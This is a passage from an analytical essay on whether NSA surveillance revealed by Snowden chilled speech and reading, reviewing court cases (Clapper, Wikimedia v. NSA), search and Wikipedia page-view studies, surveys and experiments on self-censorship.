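If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 33% of the time. But the plaintiffs had many contacts. Suppose a lawyer talks to 30 people abroad and the government has a 10% chance of intercepting the lawyer's conversations with each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it intercepts at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, made the same kind of argument without the arithmetic, and found it very likely that the government would intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' conversations. The government had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails of one lawyer's client. Alito answered that those interceptions took place under an older law, so they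 did not show that the new one would harm anybody.

The plaintiffs also argued that their precautions were themselves an injury. Alito, relying on *Laird*, called this injury self-inflicted. If reasonable fear were enough, he reasoned, people could gain the right to sue by buying a plane ticket. He added that the plaintiffs had given only one specific example of travel, a lawyer's trip to New York. He rejected for the same reason their claim that sources might refuse to speak to them, since that too would result from subjective fear.

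The Court had previously let people sue after they stopped using a river because a company was polluting it. Alito distinguished their case because nobody disputed the pollution, so the only question was whether it was reasonable for them to stay away. A change in behaviour can therefore count as an injury once the plaintiff has established that the threat is real. People under secret surveillance become cautious because, like Bentham's prisoners, they cannot find out whether anyone is watching, but for the same reason they can rarely establish the threat and bring a case.

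At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs. Alito objected that a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit. Alito pointed to other ways of testing the law. The government must give notice before it uses such interceptions in legal proceedings, and a communications company can challenge an order to assist, but neither route helps someone who has only stopped making calls.

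### Wikimedia's suit against the NSA

The Court decided *Clapper* in February 2013, less than four months before Snowden's disclosures. The ACLU's *Appeals Court Allows Wikimedia Challenge to NSA Internet Surveillance to Go Forward* describes a suit that the civil liberties group brought in 2015 for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organisations. The suit challenged Upstream, a programme under which, the plaintiffs said, the NSA copied and searched internet traffic. A district court dismissed the suit that October because the plaintiffs had not sufficiently shown that the NSA was monitoring them. An appeals court revived Wikimedia's part of the suit, holding that Wikimedia's allegations were enough at that early stage.

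Wikimedia could avoid the difficulty over plaintiffs' courage in *Laird* because it did not have to be afraid itself. If fear kept people away from certain articles, the foundation lost readers, and it could measure that loss. It offered a statistical analysis by Penney, who had studied Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Judge dismisses Wikimedia case against NSA over Upstream surveillance*, Penney concluded that public awareness of NSA surveillance was "highly likely" to have had a large-scale chilling effect on Wikipedia's users. The judge noted that the data ended in August 2014, before Wikimedia sued. Courts assess standing as of the date of the suit, and a plaintiff who wants a programme stopped must show a continuing or future harm, so an earlier fall in reading was weak evidence even if Penney had measured it well.

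The judge ruled for the government in December 2019. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, Wikimedia had not produced enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications. Even with that evidence, the state secrets privilege, which protects information whose release would endanger national security, would have ended the case. Midpage's case summary, *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, adds that the court treated both the chilling effect and the cost of precautions as speculative under *Clapper*.

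On appeal, the Fourth Circuit (2021) held that the judge had been wrong to rule against Wikimedia on standing without a trial, but it ended the suit because of the state secrets privilege. The vote was two to one, according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project. Judge Diana Gribbon Motz objected that the government could now end a suit after minimal judicial review, even when its only defences rested on "far-fetched hypotheticals". In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Wikimedia Foundation asked the Supreme Court to decide whether courts may dismiss cases on this ground and, if so, by what standards. In February 2023, the Court declined to hear the case.

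The litigation therefore ended without a trial on whether NSA surveillance had caused the fall in reading, and Wikimedia never won a ruling that the fall proved a legal harm. The Supreme Court has not set a general test for how much of a chill a plaintiff must show, and its decisions have been inconsistent. It has been more receptive to claims of a chill when a law regulates what people say than when an agency only watches. It has not overruled *Laird* or *Clapper*, so people who stop reading about a subject because the government might be watching must still show more than their own fear.

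## Searches and Wikipedia reading after June 2013

The Wikipedia analysis that the Wikimedia Foundation used in court is one of a few attempts to measure a chilling effect by comparing what people looked up before and after the Snowden disclosures. On 6 June 2013, The Guardian and The Washington Post ran stories based on secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents showed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of customers of the American phone company Verizon. Its slides on PRISM named nine internet companies as sources of data, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Stories over the next few months described the monitoring of emails, online chats and browsing histories.

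According to the slides, PRISM had been collecting data from Google since January 2009. For more than four years, the NSA could obtain records of people's searches while few of them suspected it. People's beliefs changed within days in June 2013, but as far as anyone knows the surveillance did not. If they then stopped looking up certain subjects, they were responding to the news. Penney cites a 2014 poll in which 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about the government's collection of phone and internet data.

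Researchers call this kind of event a natural experiment, because something outside their control changes one condition at a known time. The method suits research on online surveillance. Marthews and Tucker (2017) note in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that the internet has made digital surveillance much easier to study empirically. But everybody heard about PRISM in the same month, so researchers had no unexposed group like the participants White and Zimbardo did not threaten with the FBI. They have to compare sensitive subjects with ordinary ones instead, and anything else that reduced interest in sensitive subjects that summer can be mistaken for a chilling effect.

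### Google searches

Alex Marthews, who ran the advocacy group Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker of MIT's business school were the first to try this with search data. Marthews thought the disclosures might have had an effect, and Tucker suspected they hadn't. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), they tracked 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners using Google Trends, a public service that rates a search term's popularity from 0 to 100.

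*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), a later version of the paper, describes how the search terms were chosen and rated. About half came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Another third were potentially embarrassing terms, such as "eating disorder", suggested by people at a start-up centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The rest were Google's top 50 searches of 2013, included for comparison. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government, an employer, their family or a close friend.

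Raters scored "pipe bomb" 4 for trouble with the government and "agriculture" 1.05. Marthews and Tucker counted a term as sensitive if it scored above the average, which was only about 1.55, so the sensitive group included many terms that raters thought fairly safe. Marthews and Tucker then estimated how the weekly index for sensitive terms changed after 6 June relative to the other terms. They allowed for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries, and weeks in which searches rose or fell generally.

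Sources cite two different figures from this research for the fall in searches for terms that raters thought might cause trouble with the government. The figure of about 5% is for the United States and comes from Tucker's own summary in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. The figure of roughly 10% is for all eleven countries and comes from the 2015 version. Penney still used the 5% figure in 2016. A 2017 version extended the research to 41 countries.

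In the 2015 version, the index for sensitive terms fell relative to other terms by 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 points elsewhere. The average for all countries was 2.1 points, on an index whose mean was about 13. That is about 15% of the mean, not 10%, but it measures the gap that opened between sensitive terms and the rest, and part of that gap came from a slight increase in searches for the rest.

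The pattern in the United States looks like a reaction to the government in particular. Americans searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the authorities, but their searches for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend did not clearly fall. In the other countries, both kinds fell. The foreign results are harder to interpret, partly because Google had only a small market share in China and South Korea, and many of its users in China connected through services that made them appear to be elsewhere.

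Some press reports went much further than the data. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as a "wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. Google Trends also can't show how many searches people gave up, because it reports each term's share of searches, not a count.

Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012, using early June as a false starting date, and found no effect, so an ordinary summer lull does not explain the drop. Allowing for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA made no difference. When they looked only at the five weeks on either side of the disclosures, the drop in the United States was about as large as over the whole year, though less precisely measured.

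These checks do not solve a problem with the comparison terms. Google's top searches of 2013 were terms that became popular that year, many of them after 6 June. The films Man of Steel and World War Z opened that month, the actor James Gandolfini died on 19 June, and Prince George was born in July. People would have searched for these more often in the summer than in the spring even without Snowden's disclosures, which makes the other terms appear to have fallen. The check for 2012 can't detect this because the same terms had no reason to surge a year earlier. American searches for terms that might embarrass people in front of friends, family or an employer also fell, as expected if this explanation is right, by 0.3 to 0.7 index points for each extra point on the rating scale. The fall was 2.2 index points for terms that might cause trouble with the government, so a reaction to the government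 may still account for part of the result.

### Penney's Wikipedia study

Penney adapted the design to Wikipedia, which publishes the number of times people open each article. A researcher can therefore measure a drop in actual views instead of relying on Google's index. The "terrorism" section of the Homeland Security list matched 48 English articles. People opened them about 81 million times in the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014.

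Some of the articles are much more sensitive than others. Penney asked 415 online workers to rate, again from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. Improvised explosive devices scored 3.46 and car bombs 3.40, while pirates scored 2.10 and Nigeria 2.07. The average was 2.62. Penney reads this as a sign that people would be more inclined to avoid the topics, but it is below the middle of the scale, so the typical rater thought avoidance somewhat unlikely.

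The 48 articles together had an average of 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million from June onwards, a fall of 19%. This comparison alone proves little, because the average would also fall if reading had been declining steadily since 2012. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a measure before and after a dated event. The regression fits one straight line to the earlier months and another to the later ones:

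Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since + error

Y is the total number of views in a month. The other terms, with Penney's estimates for all 48 articles, are as follows:

- β₀ is the level at which the first line starts, about 2.35 million views.
- β₁ is the monthly growth before the disclosures, 47,038 views.
- β₂ is the sudden change in level in June 2013. "After" is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The estimate is a drop of 995,085 views, or more than 30% of the 2.96 million views in May.
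- β₃ is the change in monthly growth after the disclosures. The estimate is −35,518, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change at all.
- The error is whatever the two lines fail to explain in a given month.

By these figures, reading dropped sharply in June 2013, then began to grow again, though perhaps more slowly. The article on Hamas strongly affects these figures. It had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, during two wars between Hamas and Israel, compared with an average of about 72,000 in the other months. The first spike raises the line before the disclosures, and the second raises the end of the line after them.

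When Penney removed the Hamas article, the drop shrank to 693,617 views, just under 25% of the May total for the remaining 47 articles. The trend also reversed, from growth of 41,421 views a month before June 2013 to a decline of 26,092 a month afterwards (a change of −67,513). Penney took this as evidence of a long-term and possibly permanent chill.

Removing the article is reasonable, since a war explains both spikes. But in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, people opened this article about an organisation that the US government lists as terrorist more than a million times. Penney suggests that their wish to understand the war outweighed any worry about surveillance, or that the war brought in readers who were less worried to begin with. In either case, any chill did not stop many people from reading about such an organisation when they had a strong reason to.

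The long-term estimate also depends on what would have happened without Snowden. If the earlier trend had continued, the 47 articles would have had about 3.6 million views in August 2014. The later trend puts the figure at 1.9 million, which implies a loss of nearly half. But this projection assumes that interest in these subjects would have grown by more than 50% in under three years, and there is no particular reason to think it would have.

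### The fall in all Wikipedia reading

Reading of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in June 2013, according to the same kind of regression. Fear of the NSA is not a plausible explanation for most of that drop, because most articles cover subjects such as football clubs, films and villages. Penney therefore subtracts the 15% from the 25% drop for the terrorism articles, leaving about 10%. That 10% is the relevant estimate of an immediate chill, because the larger figures of 25% and 30% include the general fall in Wikipedia reading.

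School and university holidays may account for part of the general fall. The regression has no term for the time of year, and June, July and August make up three of the 17 months before the disclosures but six of the 15 months after them. If people read less of Wikipedia in summer, the later line will be too low for a reason unrelated to surveillance. Subtracting the general fall corrects for this only if the seasons affect terrorism articles as much as they affect other articles.

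Penney's article counts also exclude mobile views, which were gradually replacing desktop views, according to *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost. Penney says the figures for Wikipedia as a whole cover all platforms, so the subtraction may involve counts that aren't comparable.

Suppose 20 of every 100 views in May came from phones, and that number held steady in June while total views fell from 100 to 85. Desktop views would then have fallen from 80 to 65, or about 19%. Subtracting 19 from 25 leaves a possible chill of 6 percentage points, not 10. If phone reading instead fell faster than desktop reading, 10 points would be too low. But phone use was growing at the time, so desktop reading probably fell faster.

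The move to phones matters even more for the long-term trend. Suppose people read as much as before, but the share of reading done on phones rose from 20% in June 2013 to 33% in August 2014. Desktop views would fall from 80 to 67 per 100 total views, a 16% decline. Penney's trend line for the 47 articles also falls by 16% between those two months. A gradual move to phones could therefore produce a decline like the one Penney describes as a lasting chill, though it can't explain a sudden drop in June.

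### Terrorism articles and other articles

A fairer comparison is with other articles whose counts also leave out phones. Penney compared articles on domestic security, such as those on the CIA, the Coast Guard and air marshals, with 30 of the terrorism articles that raters had judged more sensitive. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26% in June 2013. Views of the security articles fell by a little over 19%, excluding two articles with extreme counts in some months.

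These estimates treat each month's deviation from the line as independent of the previous month's, but a month of unusually high reading often follows another. This pattern, called autocorrelation, can make a result look more certain than it is. When Penney corrected for it, the drop was 25% for the terrorism articles and 7% for the security articles.

Penney concludes that the disclosures affected one group and not the other, because the drop in terrorism articles was statistically significant and the drop in security articles was not. (Before the correction, the drop in security articles was significant by the usual standard, with a p-value of 0.010 in the table, although Penney calls it insignificant in the text.) But this doesn't establish that the two drops differ. An estimate of 25% can be just precise enough to exclude zero, while one of 7% can be too imprecise to exclude either zero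 or 25%. Penney ran a separate regression for each group and did not test the difference between them.

The published standard errors allow a rough test of the gap between the groups. The gap is about 6 percentage points before the correction, with a standard error of about 10, and about 18 points after it, with a standard error of about 12. Researchers usually want a gap to be about twice its standard error before they call it significant, and neither gap is that large. This calculation assumes that the two groups vary independently. If their readership rises and falls together, the true uncertainty is smaller, and a single regression on both groups could have allowed for that.

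Articles on infrastructure, such as airports, bridges and power cuts, support Penney better. Views of them fell by only 2% in June, about 23 points less than views of the terrorism articles, with a standard error of about 10 points. Security articles are an awkward comparison because the disclosures could have discouraged some people from reading about the CIA and led others to look it up because intelligence agencies were in the news.

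The table below shows the fitted line for each group, calculated from Penney's coefficients before correction for autocorrelation. Each drop is a percentage of the line's level in May 2013, so some figures differ from Penney's by about a percentage point. The row for the other 17 articles is the results for all 47 minus those for the 30 more sensitive ones.

| Group of articles | Jan 2012 to May 2013 | Drop in June 2013 | June 2013 to Aug 2014 |
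| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorism list, 30 more sensitive | +89% | −25% | −26% |
| Terrorism list, other 17 | +13% | −22% | −12% |
| Domestic security, 23 | +12% | −20% | −15% |
| Infrastructure, 34 | −23% | −2% | −22% |

Views of the 30 more sensitive articles fell in June, but views of the other 17, nearly all of which raters considered less sensitive, fell almost as much. If fear caused the drop, it should have been much larger for car bombs and chemical weapons than for Nigeria, pirates and nationalism. Readers may have been so unsure which subjects were dangerous that they avoided all of them, but in that case the ratings are a poor guide to which subjects a chill affects.

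The last column is also less distinctive than Penney's account suggests. Reading of all four groups declined after June 2013, as it would if people were moving to phones. It fell fastest for the more sensitive terrorism articles, but not much faster than for the infrastructure articles. Those 30 terrorism articles stand out in the first column, because reading of them had almost doubled in the 16 months before the disclosures. By August 2014 it had returned to roughly its January 2012 level. The reversal in trend is large mainly because the earlier rise was steep.

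### Fading news

This kind of rise and fall would also occur if news stories drew people to these subjects and then faded. Spring 2013 had an unusual amount of frightening news. Two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on 15 April, someone mailed President Obama a letter containing the poison ricin the same month, and North Korea was threatening nuclear attacks. Penney's list includes the articles on terrorism, jihad and improvised explosive devices, and Marthews and Tucker's terms include "pipe bomb", "ricin" and "nuclear threat". The same news could therefore have affected both studies.

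News that draws readers to the articles just before the disclosures inflates the estimated drop, because it raises the level from which reading falls and steepens the earlier upward trend. Suppose news events added 300,000 views a month to the 47 articles in April and May. With 17 months of data before June, this would raise the level projected for June, and therefore the estimated drop, by about 135,000 views. That is nearly a fifth of the 693,617 that Penney found, and it would appear even if no reader was afraid.

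Penney dealt with this problem for Hamas but not for Boston. The ammonium nitrate article may be another example. Penney also left it out of the group of 30 because of one extreme month, which the paper does not name but was probably April 2013, when ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas. Interest may also have been fading slightly before Snowden. In May 2013 the 47 articles had about 100,000 fewer views than the fitted line predicts, although a single month is weak evidence.

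Marthews and Tucker's checks do not exclude this explanation either. Their test on 2012 rules out effects that recur every June, but the Boston bombing happened only in 2013. They controlled for news coverage of the NSA and Snowden, but not of bombs. Fading news would also fit their finding that sensitive searches fell more in the United States than elsewhere, since the Boston bombing and the ricin letter were American stories. But the fall in American searches lasted for the rest of 2013, which weakens this explanation. Interest in a bombing usually fades within weeks, so it should have had little effect on a comparison between the whole spring and the whole autumn.

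### Interest in privacy and the use of other tools

If many people were frightened enough to stop reading about terrorism, some of them would likely also have tried to protect their privacy. Sören Preibusch looked for evidence of this in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), using data on American internet users from May 2013 to January 2014. Most of the measures were daily, and Preibusch compared them with their levels in the three weeks before the disclosures.

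The reaction was small and brief. On Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the share of users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the following week. By comparison, the birth of Prince George raised the share who searched for the royal baby by 1.5 percentage points in a day. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% at first but were back to normal by the fifth week, and interest in the article on privacy faded within two weeks. But news coverage of Snowden and surveillance stayed high throughout the 30 weeks that Preibusch studied.

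Few people adopted new tools. The number of Americans using Tor, a network that hides who is connecting to which website, rose by at most 10%, or 15,000 people, between the third and fifth weeks. Marthews and Tucker report that Tor's users worldwide increased fivefold in the summer and autumn of 2013, but Preibusch attributes the surge that September to criminals misusing the network.

Penney sees findings like these as in tension with a lasting chill, but the two studies measure different things. The woman in the opening example might not appear in Preibusch's data, because she had no need for Tor once she had closed her search window and may never have searched Bing for "privacy". Still, Preibusch's results make a growing chill less plausible. If most people had lost interest in the story by the end of July 2013, it is hard to see why fear of surveillance would keep more and more of them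 away from Wikipedia articles a year later. Habit would not make a chill grow, though it could keep one going after people stopped thinking about its cause.

Some of the fall on Google could be due to people switching to other search engines. DuckDuckGo attributed a rise in its daily searches to the PRISM story, but it did not publish its number of users, so the same people may have been searching more often. Marthews and Tucker considered DuckDuckGo too small to matter, because its worldwide traffic at the end of 2013 was 0.4% of Google's.

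That is small compared with Google's total searches, but so is the number of sensitive searches. If sensitive searches made up 1% of Google's traffic and fell by 5%, the drop would equal 0.05% of Google's traffic, an eighth of what DuckDuckGo was handling. People switching to DuckDuckGo could account for that entire drop without anyone having given up a subject. We don't know whether they do, because DuckDuckGo promises not to keep the records that would show it. Similarly, Penney acknowledges that people who stopped opening the Wikipedia articles may have read the same material elsewhere.

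### Size, duration and confidence

The best-supported estimate is a fall of around 5% in American searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the government, with 10% as a plausible upper figure. The fall of about 10% that remains in Penney's Wikipedia data is compatible with this but less secure. It would be smaller if desktop reading fell faster than reading in general, and it could disappear if interest in terrorism was already fading after the Boston Marathon bombing. Some chill in the United States is more likely than not, because Marthews and Tucker found the clearest effect where chilling theory predicts it, on terms that worried people because of the government. How much of the measured fall it explains is much less certain.

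The fall in searches lasted at least until December 2013, when Marthews and Tucker's data end. Penney's Wikipedia data continue to August 2014, but the decline over the later months is about what readers' move to phones would produce. Extending the data would not easily resolve this, because the Wikimedia Foundation's combined desktop and mobile counts go back only to 2015. There is therefore no good evidence either that the disclosures permanently reduced reading or that reading fully recovered.

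Daily figures would help more than a longer run of monthly ones to explain why reading fell. Fear of the NSA should have reduced reading from 6 June onwards, fading interest in the Boston bombing should have reduced it gradually from late April, and school holidays should have reduced it on different dates in different places. Monthly totals make these effects hard to distinguish. The website from which Penney took the monthly figures also supplied daily ones, so a researcher could check whether the fall began in the week of the disclosures or earlier.

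## Surveys and experiments on self-censorship, 2013 to 2026

Counts of searches and page views suggest that people looked up fewer sensitive subjects after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, but they don't show why. Within months, pollsters began asking people whether they were censoring themselves. Later, researchers ran experiments that randomly assigned some participants to receive a reminder of surveillance.

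### What writers reported

The PEN American Center, an association of writers that campaigns for free expression, emailed a questionnaire to 6,570 members in October 2013. *Chilling Effects* (2013) reports the answers of the 528 who completed it. Because they thought the government was monitoring their communications, 28% had cut back on social media or avoided it, and 24% had avoided certain topics on the phone or in emails. In addition, 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic, and 16% had avoided searches or websites that might look suspicious.

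One writer had dropped an idea for a book about civil defence in the Cold War after wondering how it would look to search for "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters". Another avoided politics on a Skype call with a Palestinian writer, for fear of making it harder for him to travel. A third mentioned national security reporters who preferred meeting in person to talking on the phone. The book may never be written, whereas the reporters replaced phone calls with meetings that took more time.

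Only 8% of the members answered, so the percentages depend heavily on which members they were. The 28% who had cut back on social media amount to about 148 people. The true share of the membership could range from about 2%, if none of the 6,042 members who did not answer had cut back, to 94%, if all of them had. Both extremes are far-fetched, but the answers alone can't show how far the true share is from 28%.

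Members chose whether to answer PEN's survey, and their reasons may have been related to their answers, a problem researchers call self-selection. PEN had already sided with the ACLU in court against NSA surveillance, and its executive director sent the invitation, so members who were angry about the subject had more reason to reply. PEN also pointed out that the most worried members may have refused to discuss surveillance on an online form, which would bias the results in the other direction. The survey's stated margin of error of 4 percentage points covers neither bias, because it measures only the chance variation in a random sample, and the respondents were not randomly selected.

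A year later PEN sent a similar questionnaire through its centres around the world. PEN America's *Global Chilling* (2015) covers 772 writers in 50 countries, grouped by whether the watchdog Freedom House rated their country free, partly free or not free. The table shows only what writers said they had done, not what they had considered doing.

| Done because of possible government monitoring | US writers, 2013 | Free countries, 2014 | Partly free, 2014 | Not free, 2014 |
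| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoided writing or speaking on a topic | 16% | 20% | 38% | 41% |
| Avoided topics in phone calls or emails | 24% | 20% | 29% | 53% |
| Cut back on or avoided social media | 28% | 31% | 40% | 41% |

PEN America concluded that self-censorship in free countries was approaching the level in countries that are not free. This was roughly true of social media and also true of searches, which 26% of writers in each group had avoided or seriously considered avoiding. But writers in unfree countries were about twice as likely to have avoided a topic in their writing and more than twice as likely to have done so in private conversation. These comparisons are shaky because only 74 of the writers said they lived in an unfree country, and 168, perhaps including some of the most cautious, did not say where they lived. PEN warned against generalising from the sample.

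### What the public reported

Rainie and Madden (2015), in *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, avoided much of the self-selection by using a panel that a polling firm had recruited at random. Of the 1,537 panel members invited to join the project, 475 (31%) answered this survey around the end of 2014. That response rate leaves room for bias, but much less than a rate of 8% does.

Among the 87% who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 34% had taken at least one of ten steps to hide information from the government. Many of these steps were not chilling effects. Changing the privacy settings on a social media account (17%) protects information without giving up any speech, and talking in person more often (14%) replaces one way of communicating with another. The steps closest to a chilling effect were avoiding certain terms in online communications (13%) and avoiding search terms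 that people thought might trigger scrutiny (11%). One person wrote, "I don't search some things that I might have before."

With a sample of this size, the true figure for search engines could be from about 7% to 15% of those who had heard of the programmes. A figure of 11% is just under a tenth of all adults. If those people had made as many sensitive searches as other people and then stopped making half of them, the total would have fallen by about 5%, which matches the best estimate from Google's US data. The survey and the search records are therefore compatible, though the match depends on a guess about how much each person cut back.

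Their fear of scrutiny had some basis. In the same survey, 65% of adults said it was acceptable for the government to monitor an American who had searched for terms related to explosives and automatic weapons.

Self-reports also mislead in ways that better sampling does not fix. People may have changed their habits for reasons other than the one the pollster has in mind. One respondent had adopted stronger passwords since the disclosures, but because of data thefts from shops. People also forget, or never notice, what they refrained from doing. Another respondent had changed nothing, "at least consciously". Someone angry about surveillance can also protest by telling a pollster that it has silenced them, even if it hasn't. Some of these errors inflate the figures and others shrink them, so simply discounting the figures will not correct them.

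Results also depend on what a survey asks. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, summarised by Festic and colleagues, Michael Latzer and colleagues found that 20% to 45% reported holding back, depending on the activity. These figures are far above Rainie and Madden's 11%, but the surveys are too different to show that the Swiss were more frightened than Americans. Latzer's respondents described their reaction to data collection in general, including by companies, while Rainie and Madden asked about steps people had taken against one government since one set of news stories.

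### The spiral of silence

People also keep quiet because of what their friends and colleagues might think. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence". People fear isolation, so they look for signs of what others believe, and they say less when they think they are in the minority. Their silence makes the minority look smaller than it is, which discourages others who share their view from speaking up.

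In August and September 2013, Keith Hampton of Rutgers University and colleagues asked 1,801 American adults how willing they would be to discuss the NSA's surveillance in various settings. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the ‘Spiral of Silence’* reports that 86% were willing to discuss it in person, but only 42% of Facebook users were willing to do so on Facebook. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the 86% were willing in at least one of four in-person settings. Between 65% and 74% were willing in each individual setting, such as the workplace or a family dinner.

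Fear of the NSA, which could collect a post more easily than a remark at dinner, is a possible but untested explanation for the remaining gap. Hampton and colleagues did not ask why people would stay silent, and they doubted that the disclosures had yet changed many people's habits. People were more willing to speak when they thought others agreed with them. The odds of joining a conversation at work were 2.92 times as high for people who thought their colleagues shared their opinion, and the corresponding ratio on Facebook was 1.91.

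The odds ratio of 2.92 compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of those who felt outnumbered at work would speak, their odds would be 1. The odds for people with sympathetic colleagues would then be 2.92, which is a chance of about 74%. They would be about one and a half times as likely to speak, although their odds would be almost three times as high.

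Fear of isolation and fear of a watcher lead to different predictions. Suppose a woman opposes her country's airstrikes and believes that most people she knows support them. If she fears losing friends, she can write under a name they don't recognise, but that won't protect her from an agency that can trace the account. Learning that her friends agree with her would remove the social risk but not the risk from the agency.

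In a survey of 484 Turkish users of X (formerly Twitter), Oz and Yanik (2024) found that those who perceived more surveillance were less willing to give opinions. Whether they thought they were in the majority made no difference. In a 2003 American survey, by contrast, people with minority opinions who thought the government was monitoring the internet were more politically active online than others, perhaps because activists have more reason to suspect that someone is watching them.

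### Reminders of surveillance

An experiment can establish the direction of influence, at least for the variable the researcher manipulates. White and Zimbardo ran such an experiment in 1975, varying the threat that a tape would go to the FBI. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes a 2016 article in which Stoycheff examined how NSA monitoring interacts with the spiral of silence.

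Stoycheff recruited 255 American adults through a commercial survey firm in January 2015. During the questionnaire, 121 of them, chosen at random, read three times that the NSA monitors the online activities of individual citizens and that the researchers could not prevent this. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to comment on it, like it, share it or write their own post. Stoycheff measured how outnumbered they felt by comparing their own opinion of the airstrikes with what they thought most Americans believed.

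The reminder did not make people less willing to speak on average, and it had no clear effect on those who felt outnumbered as a group. An effect appeared only when Stoycheff also considered whether people thought surveillance was justified. Among those who had read the reminder and accepted surveillance as necessary, people who felt outnumbered were less willing to speak, so the people who say they have nothing to hide may be the ones who conform.

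This possibility is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. Dividing the 121 people in half by their view of surveillance, and in half again by whether they felt outnumbered, leaves only about 30 in each group. Stoycheff also waited until after the reminder to ask whether surveillance was justified and what other Americans thought, so the reminder could have influenced both answers. The lack of an average effect is not strong evidence either, because with so few people and such varied answers, the two groups' averages would have had to differ by nearly 0.8 points out of 10 for the difference to be statistically significant.

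In an experiment Stoycheff published in 2023, some of the 540 American participants saw a website's notice about privacy and cookies, which track visitors, and others saw one about content moderation. According to Festic and colleagues, both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the privacy and cookie notice produced a chilling effect. This makes it less likely that people hold back merely because a notice has annoyed them.

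Another experiment, whose abstract appears in the Living Library's *Sharing is Daring*, similarly suggests that prominent notices and consent options can increase conformity, and so cause the effects that privacy law is meant to prevent. If so, a company that discloses its data collection may chill people more than one that hides it. In an experiment with 536 people in the United States and the Netherlands, Strycharz and Segijn (2024) found that the chilling effect depended on how advertisers collected people's data and was more common among the Americans.

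### Nineteen prompts in six weeks

Festic and colleagues ran the most careful experiment so far. They recruited internet users in German-speaking Switzerland who matched the online population in age, gender and education, and told them the study was about reading news online. For six weeks in September and October 2023, an app sent each participant a notification and a short news article every three days, 19 times in all. The analysis covers the 827 people who completed at least 12 prompts.

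Each article dealt with a sensitive subject, such as online dating, health apps or what people watch on Netflix. For each article, a participant had a 70% chance of receiving a version that involved surveillance. For example, the ordinary version of one article reported a new abortion ban in some American states. The surveillance version was about women deleting period-tracking apps because they worried the data could be used in connection with the ban.

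Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the article's subject online. They could search for information about it and paste in a link, or say that they weren't comfortable searching. For some subjects, they also had to answer a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, or choose "I don't feel comfortable answering this question online".

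Each person received both kinds of article at different times, so Festic and colleagues could compare people with themselves. This removes lasting differences between people, such as how talkative they are. Comfort with sharing an opinion was 0.17 points lower after a surveillance article (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). The average would fall by that much if about one person in six moved down a full point and everyone else stayed the same.

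The other two results are odds ratios, 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for disclosing personal information. Their size in percentage points depends on how many people would have been comfortable anyway. If 80% would have been, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 0.87 gives odds of 3.48, or 77.7%, a fall of 2.3 points. The table applies the same calculation to other assumed starting points.

| Comfortable after an ordinary article (assumed) | Comfortable searching after a surveillance article | Comfortable disclosing after a surveillance article |
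| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 46.5% | 43.5% |
| 80% | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| 95% | 94.3% | 93.6% |

From a starting point of 80%, the confidence intervals for the fall are about 1 to 4 percentage points for searching and 1 to 8 for disclosing. These estimates are for a person with a given starting point, so the average change in a mixed population would be slightly smaller. Festic and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small, but chance is unlikely to explain any of them.

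### Awareness of being watched or news of a danger

The articles barely changed how closely people thought they were being watched. Participants rated statements such as "My every move is watched online" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.77 after surveillance articles and 3.69 after ordinary ones, and the difference estimated by the statistical model was 0.04. If the articles reduced comfort only by making people feel more watched, each one-point increase in that feeling would have to lower comfort by more than four points, the full range of the scale.

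The general question may be a poor measure of what people have in mind at a given moment. Most participants already believed that companies and governments were watching them, and an article may only have reminded them of it. But the surveillance articles also described more specific dangers. Someone who has just read about women deleting period-tracking apps has learned that leaving traces about abortion can be dangerous, and may hold back on that subject without feeling more watched in general.

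On this reading, the prospect of a consequence chills people much more than awareness of observation alone. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because the same articles introduced both. A version with bad news unrelated to surveillance, such as fraud on dating sites, would help, much as the content moderation notice did in Stoycheff's later experiment.

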